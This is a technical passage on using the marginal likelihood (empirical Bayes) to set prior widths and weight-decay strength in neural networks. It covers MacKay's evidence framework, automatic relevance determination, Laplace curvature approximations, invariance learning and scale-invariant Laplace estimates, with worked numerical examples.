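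Developers usually train language models with AdamW and normalisation layers, so the last two rows apply. A developer who wants the premise to hold exactly would have to put the penalty in the loss and apply it to weights whose scale affects the function. Given the noise, the penalty's strength then corresponds to a definite prior width, which the data can help to set.

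## How the marginal likelihood sets the strength of a prior

A developer who uses a Gaussian prior still has to choose its width $s$. Empirical Bayes means choosing the width that maximises the marginal likelihood, the denominator in Bayes' theorem, which is an integral over the weights:

$$p(D \mid s) = \int p(D \mid w)\, p(w \mid s)\, dw$$

The likelihood $p(D \mid w)$ scores one setting of the weights, while the integral scores the prior. Many papers call the integral the "evidence".

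### Predicting the data one point at a time

The rules of probability split the marginal likelihood into a product of predictions. For the three measurements in the straight-line example,

$$p(D \mid s) = p(y_1 \mid s)\; p(y_2 \mid y_1, s)\; p(y_3 \mid y_1, y_2, s)$$

The first factor is the density that the prior alone gives to $y_1$. The second is the density that the posterior after $y_1$ gives to $y_2$, and the third uses the posterior after both. Reordering the measurements changes the factors but not their product. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the densities are:

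| Prior width $s$ | $y_1 = 1.8$ | $y_2 = 2.0$ | $y_3 = 2.2$ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.033 |
| 1.4 | 0.13 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.038 |
| 10 | 0.028 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.0087 |

The widest prior predicts the second and third measurements best, because it hardly pulls the estimate towards zero. But this gain is much smaller than its loss on the first measurement, where its predictions are spread from about $-28$ to $28$. The product is highest at $s = 1.4$, which corresponds to $\lambda = 0.13$.

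A prior that is too narrow does much worse than one that is too wide. With $s = 0.1$, the predictions stay close to zero, and the product is about 25 million times lower than its maximum. With $s = 10$, it is only about four times lower.

### Best fit and Occam penalty

A different factorisation, which MacKay set out in *Bayesian Interpolation* in 1992, separates the quality of the fit from the cost of flexibility. Suppose there is one weight, with a prior that is flat over a range $\Delta_{\text{prior}}$ and a posterior with a single peak of width $\Delta_{\text{post}}$. The integral is roughly the height of the peak times its width:

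$$p(D) \approx p(D \mid \hat{w}) \times \frac{\Delta_{\text{post}}}{\Delta_{\text{prior}}}$$

The first term is the likelihood of the best fit. The second is less than one, and its negative logarithm is the Occam penalty. If the prior allows a parameter a range of 100 and the data narrow that range to 1, the penalty is $\log 100 \approx 4.6$. MacKay interprets the model as 100 submodels of equal size, only one of which is consistent with the data.

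For $d$ weights with a Gaussian posterior, the same idea gives

$$\log p(D \mid s) = \log p(D \mid \hat{w}) + \left[\log p(\hat{w} \mid s) + \frac{d}{2}\log 2\pi - \frac{1}{2}\log\det H\right]$$

Here $\hat{w}$ is the MAP estimate and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the negative log posterior at that point. A narrow posterior has high curvature, so the determinant of $H$ is large. The bracket is the Occam penalty with its sign reversed. The formula is exact for linear models with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior. For neural networks it is the Laplace approximation, which replaces the posterior with a Gaussian centred on the trained weights.

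The penalty applies only to what the data rule out. In the straight-line example, the measurements determine $a + b$ quite precisely but give no information about $a - b$. The posterior for $a - b$ is as wide as its prior, so the ratio of widths is 1 and the penalty is zero.

### Why a flexible model gives each data set a low probability

A model's probabilities for all possible data sets must add up to one, so a model that could produce many different data sets can't give much probability to each. *Bayesian model choice*, a set of University of Edinburgh course notes, illustrates this with two dice, one with ten sides and one with a million. A roll of 5 has probability 1/10 under the first and 1/1,000,000 under the second, so it favours the ten-sided die by 100,000 to 1. A roll of 63,823 is just as likely as a 5 on the million-sided die, but impossible on the ten-sided one. The marginal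 likelihood therefore favours the narrow model only when the data are the kind that model predicts.

A model with more weights isn't always more flexible. MacKay fitted several types of curve to 37 noisy points. When he used polynomials, the marginal likelihood eventually fell as he added terms, because each new term allowed new shapes. When he used sums of equally spaced bumps of a fixed width, it showed no such fall, because extra bumps eventually stopped allowing significantly different curves. The Occam penalty depends on the range of functions a network's prior makes probable, so a large network need not have a large penalty.

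The score is also open to abuse. MacKay's "Sure Thing" hypothesis predicts exactly the data set that occurred, so it has a higher marginal likelihood than any sensible model. He replies that it belongs to an immense class of similar hypotheses, one for each possible data set, so each should get a correspondingly tiny prior probability. The reply works, but it means that the marginal likelihood is safest for comparing a modest number of priors that someone could have proposed before seeing the data.

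### One width for ten weights

The simplest case with many weights has one measurement of each, $z_i = w_i + \text{noise}$, where the noise has variance 1 and every weight has the same Gaussian prior with variance $s^2$. A measurement is then the sum of two independent Gaussian variables, so averaging over the weights gives each $z_i$ a Gaussian distribution with variance $1 + s^2$. For $n$ measurements,

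$$\log p(z \mid s) = -\frac{n}{2}\log\left(2\pi(1 + s^2)\right) - \frac{1}{2(1 + s^2)}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i^2$$

The first term falls as the prior widens, and the second rises. Setting the derivative to zero gives $1 + s^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum z_i^2$. Noise alone would produce a mean square of about 1, so the formula attributes any excess to the weights. A variance can't be negative, so the maximum is at

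$$s^2 = \max\left(0,\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i^2 - 1\right)$$

Suppose the ten measurements are 3.0, −1.5, 1.2, 0.9, −0.8, 0.6, −0.5, 0.4, −0.3 and 0.0. Their mean square is 1.5, so $s^2 = 0.5$ and $\lambda = \sigma^2/s^2 = 2$. This calculation sets $\lambda$ without holding back any data or trying several values. The MAP estimate of each weight is $z_i s^2/(1 + s^2)$, a third of its measurement, so the measurement of 3.0 gives an estimate of 1.0.

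Averaging over the weights is essential here. Maximising the joint density of the data and weights over $w$ and $s$ together would set every weight to zero whatever the measurements are, because the Gaussian density at $w_i = 0$ is $1/(s\sqrt{2\pi})$, which grows without limit as $s$ shrinks.

A stricter objection is that a prior should be fixed before the data come in, and this one was not. MacKay at first had the same worry. He answers that the full Bayesian treatment also puts a prior on $s$ and averages over it, and that using the single best $s$ approximates this well when the marginal likelihood has a sharp peak. The ten measurements in the example don't produce a sharp peak, since $s^2 = 0.5$ is only 1.6 times as probable as $s^2 = 0$ if both were equally probable beforehand. With a thousand measurements and the same mean square, the ratio would exceed $10^{20}$.

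### A width for each weight

If each weight has its own prior variance, the same calculation applies to each measurement separately:

$$s_i^2 = \max\left(0,\; z_i^2 - 1\right)$$

For $|z_i|$ above 1, the estimate of the weight becomes $z_i - 1/z_i$. For $|z_i|$ of 1 or less, it is exactly zero.

| Measurement | Estimate with a shared width | Estimate with separate widths |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 2.67 |
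| −1.5 | −0.50 | −0.83 |
| 1.2 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| 0.9 | 0.30 | 0 |
| −0.8 | −0.27 | 0 |

With separate widths, the other five estimates are also zero. A squared penalty of fixed strength never gives exact zeros, as the earlier comparison with L1 showed, but here the prior's width goes to zero. When $|z_i|$ is below 1, widening the prior makes the measurement less probable, so the marginal likelihood is highest at $s_i = 0$, where the prior allows only the value zero.

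An L1 penalty that also sets measurements of magnitude up to 1 to zero would give 2.0, −0.5 and 0.2 for the first three measurements. With a separate prior width for each weight, the magnitude shrinks by only $1/|z_i|$, so large weights are nearly unchanged.

The pruning is lenient, though. If a weight is truly zero, its measurement is pure noise, which exceeds 1 in absolute value 32% of the time, so nearly a third of the useless weights survive. Maximisation keeps any weight that improves the log marginal likelihood, however small the gain. For the measurement of 1.2, the best width improves it by only 0.04 over removing the weight. *Automatic Laplace Collapsed Sampling* (Lovick, Yallup and Handley, 2026) cites a conventional scale on which a difference of about 2 counts as strong, and a single measurement would have to reach about 2.6 to produce that difference.

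A shared width is much less sensitive to noise. With a million useless weights, the mean of $z_i^2$ would almost certainly be within 0.005 of 1, so every estimate would be practically zero. Separate widths can remove individual weights because each width depends on a single measurement, but this also makes them vulnerable to noise.

### Automatic relevance determination

Automatic relevance determination (ARD), which MacKay developed with Radford Neal, is a compromise between these two extremes. It gives each input variable of a network its own prior width, which all the weights leading out of that input share. If an input doesn't help predict the output, its width should shrink towards zero, and its weights should shrink with it. Ordinary weight decay can't do this, because it applies equally to useful and useless inputs.

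In *Bayesian Non-Linear Modeling for the Prediction Competition*, MacKay used the method in a 1993 contest to predict a building's energy use from the weather and the time. His inputs included moving averages of temperature, humidity, sunlight and wind over several periods, and he didn't know in advance which would matter. Judging by the fitted widths, the most relevant inputs for hot water were the time of year and the current temperature. The average humidity over 72 hours was also relevant, though the current humidity was not. The widths allow a modest form of inspection, since they show which inputs a network relies on but not what it computes from them.

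His entry won by a clear margin. To find out how much ARD had contributed, he trained the final networks further with only three prior widths in total. Their error on held-out data rose by 5% to 30%. On the competition's test data, the typical error without ARD was 10% larger for electricity and 4% larger for cooling water, but 7% smaller for hot water. MacKay suggests that ARD may have helped most by guiding his choice of inputs.

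### Sparse Bayesian learning

Tipping (2001), in *Sparse Bayesian Learning and the Relevance Vector Machine*, gave each weight's prior its own width. His models are weighted sums of fixed functions of the input. The relevance vector machine uses a constant and one function for each training example, which measures how similar a new input is to that example. With $N$ examples it has $N + 1$ weights, enough to overfit badly without a prior. During training, many of the widths go to zero and their functions drop out. Tipping reports that the resulting models predict about as well as the support vector machine, a leading method of the time with the same form, and typically need far fewer functions.

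The weights no longer have separate measurements, so the rule for removing one is slightly more complicated. Faul and Tipping, in *Analysis of Sparse Bayesian Learning*, showed that if the other widths are held fixed, the best width for weight $i$ is

$$s_i^2 = \max\left(0,\; \frac{Q_i^2 - S_i}{S_i^2}\right)$$

$Q_i$ measures how well function $i$ explains what the other functions leave unexplained. $S_i$ measures how much including the function would spread out the model's predictions. In the example with one measurement per weight, $Q_i = z_i$ and $S_i = 1$, which gives back $z_i^2 - 1$.

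Because $Q_i$ and $S_i$ depend on the other widths, the algorithm must go through the weights repeatedly. A function that has dropped out can return if its $Q_i^2$ later exceeds its $S_i$. Faul and Tipping proved that an update never lowers the marginal likelihood, whatever the order of the updates. They also settled a doubt about whether the zeros in the original method were genuine. Its widths only approached zero, and limited numerical precision made it impossible to confirm that they would reach it.

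The exact zeros require a prior over widths that is flat on a logarithmic scale. Tipping notes that other priors would typically leave small non-zero weights, which someone would have to remove by setting a threshold. He also considers two identical functions. The marginal likelihood depends only on the sum of their prior variances, so the algorithm may keep either or both. A function's presence in the final model therefore doesn't show that the data favoured it over a duplicate.

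### MacKay's procedure for networks

A neural network's output is not a weighted sum of fixed functions, so the integral has no exact formula. MacKay (1992) extended his method to this case in *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks*. He approximated the posterior around the trained weights by a Gaussian and used its curvature to adjust the penalty.

The central quantity is the effective number of parameters, which counts how many directions in weight space the data determine. If the negative log-likelihood has curvature $h_i$ in direction $i$, then

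$$d_{\text{eff}} = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{h_i}{h_i + 1/s^2}$$

Each term is the fraction of the information about one direction that comes from the data rather than the prior. It is near 1 where the data dominate and near 0 where the prior does. For the straight line with $\sigma = 0.5$ and $s = 1$, the direction of $a + b$ contributes 0.96 and the direction of $a - b$ contributes 0, so the model has two weights but only 0.96 effective parameters.

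At the maximum of the marginal likelihood, the prior variance is the sum of the squared weights divided by the effective number of parameters. Dividing by $d$ would give too small a value, since the prior has already pulled the undetermined weights to zero. The procedure is:

1. Train the network with some initial values of $s$ and $\sigma$.
2. Compute the curvature at the trained weights, and from it $d_{\text{eff}}$.
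3. Update both variances:

$$s^2 \leftarrow \frac{\|\hat{w}\|^2}{d_{\text{eff}}}, \qquad \sigma^2 \leftarrow \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} (y_i - f(x_i, \hat{w}))^2}{N - d_{\text{eff}}}$$

4. Continue training with $\lambda = \sigma^2/s^2$, and repeat until the values settle.

In the example with ten measurements and known noise variance, starting from $s^2 = 1$ makes each estimate half its measurement. The squared estimates add up to 3.75 and $d_{\text{eff}}$ is 5, so the new $s^2$ is $3.75/5 = 0.75$. The next two rounds give 0.64 and 0.59, approaching the exact answer of 0.5.

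The noise update corrects for the network having fitted some of the noise. For the straight line, the two updates set both the prior width and the noise level from the data. They settle at $\sigma = 0.2$, which is also the usual sample standard deviation of the three measurements, with divisor $N - 1$. The penalty $\lambda$ then falls from 0.13 to 0.02.

MacKay first tested the approach on curves, where the Gaussian formula is exact. For one set of 37 points, the marginal likelihood favoured $1/s^2 = 2.5$, with an uncertainty range from 1.3 to 5.0. He checked this value against errors on two test sets, each more than twice the size of the training data. The values that gave the lowest error on each test set lay on either side of 2.5, and the gap between them was wider than his uncertainty range.

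MacKay also used the marginal likelihood to compare different kinds of prior. Among priors favouring smooth curves, the one with the highest marginal likelihood was stiffer for a smooth data set than for one with sharp corners. The smooth data came from a Hermite function, a polynomial multiplied by a bell curve, and the Hermite model's marginal likelihood was over a million times that of any alternative. He proved that if one of the candidates generated the data, its log marginal likelihood is on average higher than that of any other fixed model. This result is less reassuring when none of the candidates is true, as is normal with neural networks.

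MacKay reports that a network's marginal likelihood correlates well with its performance on new data, provided that the model suits the problem. Thodberg, in *Bayesian Backprop in Action*, applied the framework to spectroscopy data at the Danish Meat Research Institute and also found that the networks with the highest marginal likelihood generalised well. These networks were small, and researchers dispute whether the correlation holds for modern ones.

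### Comparison with cross-validation

The usual alternative is cross-validation. The developer divides the data into parts, trains on all but one, measures the error on the part left out, and repeats this for each part and each candidate value of $\lambda$. A version that needs less computation uses a single held-out validation set. Tipping calls cross-validation "wasteful both of data and computation".

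The marginal likelihood uses all the data for training, which matters most when data are scarce. It also avoids the noise from splitting the data at random, although its optimum still varies between training sets.

The greatest difference is in how many constants can be tuned. MacKay tuned 28 at once in each of his competition networks, because the gradient of the marginal likelihood can be used to adjust all of them during a single training run. Testing every combination of two values per constant would take 268 million runs, and each of his took about a day. A random search would need far fewer runs but would explore very little of the space. Tuning so many constants brings back some of the risk of overfitting, as the separate widths showed. MacKay advises caution about maximising over many constants at once, but justified doing so in his case because he expected the relevance of each input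 to be roughly independent of the relevance of the others.

For his competition entry, he couldn't compute the marginal likelihood itself reliably enough to rank his networks, so he ranked them by validation error. He trained on only a quarter of the data, partly for speed, and used the rest for validation. The contest is good evidence for setting penalties by the update formula, but he still relied on held-out data.

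Cross-validation measures error on new data directly and doesn't require a prior. It can tune AdamW's weight decay, the stopping time or the learning rate, none of which has a marginal likelihood in the usual sense. It also depends less on the model's assumptions. MacKay acknowledges that with a poorly chosen regulariser, the prior width that maximises the marginal likelihood often isn't the one that generalises best, and that this happened in his own network experiments. He recommends treating such a failure as a sign that the prior is wrong and looking for a better one, but a developer can only notice the failure by testing on held-out data.

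The computation each method needs depends on the size of the network. Cross-validation multiplies the training time by the number of runs. MacKay's procedure needs only one run, but it also needs the curvature matrix, which has $d^2$ entries. He found this manageable for a few hundred weights. For the GPT-2 models with 124 million weights discussed earlier, the matrix would have about $1.5 \times 10^{16}$ entries. Computing the integral directly is no easier. Lovick and colleagues note that the computation needed for nested sampling, a standard technique for this in the physical sciences, grows roughly as the cube of the number of parameters, which makes it impractical beyond about 100.

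## Estimating the marginal likelihood of deep networks

The marginal likelihood is the likelihood averaged over the prior. Drawing random weights from the prior to estimate this average doesn't work for a deep network, because nearly every draw fits the data badly. If the data halve the plausible range of the weights in each of 1,000 directions, only about one draw in $10^{301}$ lands in the region that supplies almost all of the average. A grid is also impractical, since ten values for each of 1,000 weights would make $10^{1000}$ points. Practical methods therefore start from trained weights and estimate how much prior probability lies on nearby weights that fit about as well.

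### The Laplace estimate term by term

The usual starting point is still MacKay's Gaussian formula. Let $\delta = 1/s^2$ be the precision of the prior, and let $C$ be the curvature matrix of the negative log-likelihood at the trained weights $\hat{w}$. Writing out the Gaussian prior gives

$$\log p(D \mid s) \approx \log p(D \mid \hat{w}) - \frac{1}{2}\log\det(C + \delta I) + \frac{d}{2}\log\delta - \frac{\delta}{2}\|\hat{w}\|^2$$

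The first term is the fit and the last is the familiar penalty on large weights. The two middle terms belong together. If $C$ has curvature $h_i$ in direction $i$, they add up to

$$-\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\log\left(1 + \frac{h_i}{\delta}\right)$$

Each direction contributes the logarithm of the ratio of the posterior's width to the prior's. If $h_i$ is 99 times $\delta$, the posterior is a tenth as wide as the prior, which lowers the log marginal likelihood by $\log 10 \approx 2.3$.

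For the straight-line example with $\sigma = 0.5$, the terms are:

| Term | $s = 1$ | $s = 10$ |
|---|---|---|
| Fit | −0.88 | −0.84 |
| Curvature and prior precision | −1.61 | −3.89 |
| Size of the weights | −0.92 | −0.01 |
| Total | −3.41 | −4.74 |

The totals are the logarithms of 0.033 and 0.0087, the same values that came from predicting the measurements one at a time. The wide prior hardly penalises the weights, but its total is lower because the data rule out so much of that prior.

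The match is exact only because the model is linear. For a deep network, the formula uses only the height and curvature of the posterior at one point and assumes this point is a peak.

### Approximating the curvature

Besides being too large to compute, a deep network's exact curvature can be negative in some directions, where a Gaussian has no meaningful width. The standard replacement is the Gauss-Newton matrix:

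$$C \approx \sum_{n=1}^{N} J_n^\top \Lambda_n J_n$$

$J_n$ measures how much the outputs for example $n$ change with each weight, and $\Lambda_n$ is the curvature of the loss as a function of those outputs. With squared error and noise variance $\sigma^2$, $\Lambda_n$ is $1/\sigma^2$. The Gauss-Newton matrix never has negative curvature. It leaves out the curvature of the network itself by treating the outputs as linear in the weights near $\hat{w}$. The omitted part is zero when the network fits every example perfectly, and grows with the errors.

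The Gauss-Newton matrix is still $d \times d$. The remedy that needs the least computation is to keep only its diagonal, which ignores all trade-offs between weights. In the straight-line example, a higher intercept can make up for a lower slope, but this approximation treats $a$ and $b$ as separately determined. It underestimates the marginal likelihood by a factor of 2.6 at $s = 1$ and 24.5 at $s = 10$. The error is larger for wide priors, so the best width falls from 1.4 to 1.0 and the penalty $\lambda$ nearly doubles, from 0.13 to 0.25.

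The Kronecker-factored form (KFAC) is a compromise that ignores links between layers and represents each layer's block by two smaller matrices. One describes the layer's inputs and the other describes how sensitive the network's output is to the layer's output, both averaged over the data. Combining the averages ignores any tendency for large inputs to coincide with high or low sensitivity. Suppose a single weight has an input of 2 and a sensitivity of 0 on one example, and an input of 0 and a sensitivity of 2 on another. With $\Lambda_n = 1$, its true curvature is $2^2 \times 0^2 + 0^2 \times 2^2 = 0$, so the data do not constrain it. The Kronecker form gives $\frac{1}{2}(2^2 + 0^2)(0^2 + 2^2) = 8$.

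A feed-forward layer of the GPT-2 models discussed earlier, with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, shows how much storage each form saves:

| Form | What it ignores | Entries for this layer |
|---|---|---|
| Gauss-Newton | The network's own curvature | 5.6 trillion |
| Kronecker-factored | Also links between layers, and coincidences between inputs and sensitivities | 10 million |
| Diagonal | Also all remaining links between weights | 2.4 million |

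### Tuning the prior during training

MacKay's procedure alternates between training a network and updating its prior. Immer, Bauer and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Marginal Likelihood Estimation for Model Selection in Deep Learning*, made this practical for larger networks by doing both in a single run. They gave each layer its own prior precision. On image data, they paused training every ten epochs (passes over the data) to compute the curvature and take 100 gradient steps on the precisions. These steps need little computation because changing $\delta$ doesn't change $C$. With Kronecker factors, a run took about twice as long as ordinary training, which is only enough time for cross-validation to try two settings. The method reliably tuned about 400 constants at once in a ResNet.

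The experiments used MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes) and CIFAR-10. The table gives test accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs for the two tuned versions. The diagonal version also replaced the Gauss-Newton matrix with a simpler one built from the gradients of the loss.

| Data and network | Baseline | Tuned, Kronecker | Tuned, diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|
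| MNIST, fully connected | 98.22 | 98.38 | 97.05 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 99.40 | 99.46 | 99.45 |
| Fashion-MNIST, fully connected | 88.09 | 89.83 | 85.72 |
| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional | 91.39 | 92.06 | 91.69 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 77.41 | 80.46 | 80.17 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 83.73 | 86.11 | 85.82 |

The Kronecker version did better than the baseline every time. The diagonal version, an approximation that MacKay had called "no good", fell short of the baseline only on the fully connected networks.

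The comparison is imperfect, however, because the cross-validated baselines came from an earlier paper and the ResNet baseline used published settings instead of cross-validation. When Immer and colleagues added data augmentation, which trains on altered copies of the images, the ResNet baseline caught up in accuracy, although its probabilities were still less reliable. Their method matched or beat cross-validated alternatives on six of eight small regression problems. On one of the other two, about yachts, the version with the full Gauss-Newton matrix did far worse than a cross-validated Laplace method, with a negative log-likelihood of 5.89 per test point against 1.01.

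They also ranked about 40 trained networks per data set by their estimated marginal likelihood. The rank correlation with test accuracy was 0.97 on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a version with 100 classes. It was 0.69 on Fashion-MNIST, where a much smaller network often scored higher than a slightly more accurate one. The networks varied greatly in width and depth, so these correlations don't show that the score can separate close competitors.

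Tuning during training also breaks an assumption of the Laplace estimate, since the weights have not yet reached a peak of the posterior. *Online Laplace Model Selection Revisited* (Lin, Antorán and Hernández-Lobato, 2023) provides a partial justification for using the estimate anyway. At any moment in training, one can replace the network with a linear model that matches its outputs and their rates of change at the current weights, and whose marginal likelihood has an exact formula. The paper proves that the estimate used during training never exceeds this marginal likelihood, and equals it once the weights and the prior have both settled.

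In Lin and colleagues' experiments, tuning during training gave the best test likelihood, or close to it, on five small regression problems. But the estimates peaked very early, before the test error reached its minimum, and they caution that the estimates may apply to the network itself only after training has fully converged. Their networks had one hidden layer of 50 units and could be trained to convergence, but the GPT-2 models discussed earlier were trained for barely one pass over their data.

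### Choosing an invariance

So far the marginal likelihood has only been used to set the strength of a prior. It can also be used to choose between structures that reach the same training loss. Suppose the training data contain a handwritten digit and a rotated copy with the same label, which is one of ten possible labels. A flexible network can learn both labels perfectly, and so can a network whose output doesn't change under rotation, so both reach the same training loss. Before training, a model that treats the images as unrelated gives the pair of labels a probability of $\frac{1}{10} \times \frac{1}{10}$. A model that ignores rotation gives $\frac{1}{10} \times 1$, because the first label determines the second, so its marginal likelihood is ten times higher.

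Immer, van der Ouderaa and colleagues (2022) applied this idea in *Invariance Learning in Deep Neural Networks with Differentiable Laplace Approximations*. Their network averages its outputs over randomly transformed copies of each image. Six numbers set the range of the transformations: horizontal and vertical shifts, rotation, horizontal and vertical scaling, and shear. Setting all six to zero gives an ordinary network. The training loss gives no reason to increase them, because averaging only restricts the functions that the network can compute. The researchers instead adjusted them using the gradient of the Laplace estimate, whose Kronecker factors they adapted to the averaging.

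They built data sets with known symmetries, such as MNIST with randomly rotated digits. With a fully connected network, the learned ranges matched the transformations they had applied. The table shows test accuracy for a ResNet on two versions of CIFAR-10. Augerino is an earlier method that rewards wider ranges by a fixed amount.

| Method | Randomly rotated images | Original images |
|---|---|---|
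| No learned invariance | 54.2% | 74.1% |
| Augerino | 75.4% | 79.0% |
| Marginal likelihood | 79.5% | 84.2% |

The network without learned invariance also had its prior strength tuned by the marginal likelihood, so the difference comes from the invariance. None of these three methods used hand-chosen augmentation, which an engineer would normally try first.

This is probably the best demonstration that the marginal likelihood can select the kind of prior as well as its strength. The researchers still had to supply the six candidate transformations, and the choice among them was sometimes wrong. On a version of CIFAR-10 with rescaled images, some networks learned to ignore shifts instead of changes of scale. Immer and colleagues suspect this happened because their model treated horizontal and vertical scaling as independent, whereas the images had been scaled in both directions together.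 The quality of the curvature approximation mattered more here than it had for setting penalties, and diagonal approximations gave worse results.

### Newer and larger networks

These experiments used image classifiers that are small by current standards. More recent work has applied the estimate to transformers. *Machine Learning-Driven Analysis of kSZ Maps to Predict CMB Optical Depth τ* (2025) describes Laplace tuning, both during and after training, for a network that infers a cosmological quantity from sky maps. The network combines a Swin Transformer, which is designed for images, with ordinary layers.

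General-purpose software has also made it easier to compare ways of tuning the prior. *laplax* (2025) presents a library that can set the prior by the marginal likelihood or by the quality of the network's predictions. Its published results cover 16 pairs of runs that differ only in this choice. Tuning by predictions gave the lower prediction loss in nine pairs, and tuning by the marginal likelihood did so in seven. The marginal likelihood required less computation.

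A common method for large networks averages over the weights in the last layer and treats the earlier weights as fixed. This saves much computation but leaves out the Occam penalty for almost the whole network. The 2022 invariance paper notes that such methods had failed to learn invariances on complex image data.

*Large language models as uncertainty-calibrated optimizers for experimental discovery* (2025) fine-tunes a language model using the marginal likelihood of a different model, a Gaussian process, which is a prior directly over functions. The language model turns each input into a list of numbers, and the Gaussian process predicts experimental results from those numbers. The marginal likelihood averages over the Gaussian process's functions, but training still picks a single value for each of the language model's weights, so the weights receive no Occam penalty.

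Storage alone wouldn't rule out a Kronecker-factored estimate for a language model. For the GPT-2 layer above, the two factors have only about four times as many entries as the layer has weights. The conditions from the earlier sections are harder to meet. AdamW's weight decay doesn't correspond to a fixed prior. Normalisation layers make the function insensitive to the size of many weights, which is why Immer and his co-authors removed batch normalisation from their ResNets in 2021.

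### The variational lower bound

The main alternative to the Laplace estimate replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution $q(w)$, whose parameters training can adjust. For any choice of $q$,

$$\log p(D \mid s) \ge \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log p(D \mid w)\right] - \mathrm{KL}\left(q(w)\,\|\,p(w \mid s)\right)$$

The first term is the average fit of weights drawn from $q$. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far $q$ is from the prior and acts as the Occam penalty. The right-hand side is a lower bound on the log marginal likelihood, and the gap between them is the divergence between $q$ and the true posterior.

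The bound doesn't require the weights to be at a peak, and it can be estimated from small batches of data during training. But the gap can differ between priors, so maximising the bound may favour a prior whose posterior is easy to approximate. The usual choice for $q$ gives each weight an independent Gaussian. In the straight-line example, the best such bound equals the diagonal Laplace estimate, so it also selects a width of 1.0 instead of 1.4. For deep networks, the 2022 invariance paper reports that independent Gaussians had failed at model selection.

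Researchers can also train a network with the bound without using it to choose the prior. Salem and Kim trained their image transformers with a variational bound but set the baseline rate for dropping weights by hand, trying values of 0.1 and 0.5.

### One peak stands for many

The Laplace estimate measures the volume around one set of trained weights, but a network's posterior has many peaks. Some are copies of each other, because reordering the hidden units in a layer, together with their connections, changes the weights but not the function. A layer with 64 units has $64!$ orderings, so counting all the corresponding peaks adds about 205 to the log marginal likelihood if they don't overlap. For a layer with 128 units, it adds about 496. This correction affects comparisons between architectures of different sizes, but cancels out when comparing prior widths for one architecture. Other peaks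 correspond to different functions, and their contributions may not cancel.

The shape of a single peak can also be far from Gaussian. Consider a network with one hidden unit,

$$f(x) = c\,\max(0, ax)$$

with positive weights $a$ and $c$ and positive inputs. Its output is $acx$, so all pairs with the same product compute the same function. Suppose the data lie exactly on $y = x$. The best weights then form the curve $ac = 1$. The fit depends on the data only through $\kappa = \sum x_n^2/\sigma^2$, and we can take $\kappa = 100$.

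At $a = c = 1$, the Laplace estimate is highest at a precision of about 0.50. The Gaussian approximation then has a standard deviation of 1.4 along the direction in which $a$ rises and $c$ falls. Moving one standard deviation in this direction leads to $a = 2$, $c = 0$, where the network outputs zero for every input. The log-likelihood at this point is 50 lower than on the curve, but the approximation still gives it a fairly high density.

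*Tubular Riemannian Laplace Approximations for Bayesian Neural Networks* (David, 2025) replaces the Gaussian with a tube that follows such a valley through weight space. In experiments with a ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, the method's predicted probabilities were about as reliable as those of an ensemble of separately trained networks, and training took a fifth of the computation. The method draws samples from the tube and deliberately avoids computing the marginal likelihood, so it can't be used to set a prior.

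### The same function, different answers

The one-unit network has a second problem. Multiplying $a$ by $\alpha$ and dividing $c$ by $\alpha$ leaves the function unchanged, but the Laplace estimate changes. Pal and Rai (2026), in *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks*, worked this out in full. (A ReLU is a unit of this kind, which applies $\max(0, \cdot)$ to its input.) With $q = (\alpha a)^2 + (c/\alpha)^2$ for the squared length of the weights, the part of the estimate that varies is

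$$\frac{1}{2}\log\frac{\delta}{\kappa q + \delta} - \frac{\delta q}{2}$$

Setting its derivative with respect to $\delta$ to zero gives $\delta^2 + \kappa q\,\delta - \kappa = 0$, so the selected precision is

$$\delta^\star = \frac{-\kappa q + \sqrt{\kappa^2 q^2 + 4\kappa}}{2}$$

For $a = c = 1$ and $\kappa = 100$, this gives:

| $\alpha$ | Weights into and out of the unit | Squared length $q$ | Selected precision | Prior width |
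|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 3 and 1/3 | 9.1 | 0.11 | 3.0 |

The selected precision is close to $1/q$. This agrees with MacKay's update, which divides the squared length of the weights by the effective number of parameters, here almost exactly one. The estimated marginal likelihood falls by a factor of about 4.5, although both pairs of weights give identical predictions.

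The exact marginal likelihood doesn't have this problem, because it averages over all the weights rather than starting from a particular pair. For data on $y = x$, numerical integration gives a best precision of about 0.60.

Pal and Rai's repair rescales each hidden unit to a standard form before computing the estimate. If $u$ is the length of the unit's incoming weights, including its bias, and $v$ is the length of its outgoing weights, the standard form satisfies

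$$u^{1-\gamma} = v^{\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.5$ the two lengths are equal, with $\gamma = 0$ the incoming length is 1, and with $\gamma = 1$ the outgoing length is 1. Adjusting one layer changes its neighbours, so the algorithm cycles through the units until they stop changing. Every rescaled version of a network then reaches the same standard form and gets the same estimate. The marginal likelihood can also be used to choose $\gamma$. In the one-unit example, every version returns to $a = c = 1$ and a precision of 0.50. This precision is now consistent, but it differs from the exact 0.60 because the approximation is still a single Gaussian.

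To test the repair, Pal and Rai trained a network on Fashion-MNIST and made 20 randomly rescaled copies that gave the same outputs. Under the standard method, the largest selected precision was 4.1 times the smallest, and the log marginal likelihood varied by 34,700. When the method accounted for uncertainty about the weights, the probability of a class differed by up to 0.26 between copies. The repair removed this variation to within numerical error.

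Rescaling could also change which architecture the standard estimate favoured. For two CIFAR-10 networks, one with layers of 64 units and the other with layers of 128, the repaired estimate favoured the smaller one. When Pal and Rai rescaled the smaller network strongly and the larger one weakly, the standard estimate favoured the larger one in all 400 comparisons. Rescaling both equally strongly almost never changed the ranking.

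One could object that real training doesn't produce such lopsided weights, because weight decay favours balanced ones, as in the earlier example of two successive weights. The rescaled weights are therefore not a MAP estimate, which the Laplace formula assumes. Pal and Rai provide some support for this objection. When they retrained the Fashion-MNIST network instead of rescaling it, the standard deviation of the log precision was 0.016, compared with 0.356 under rescaling.

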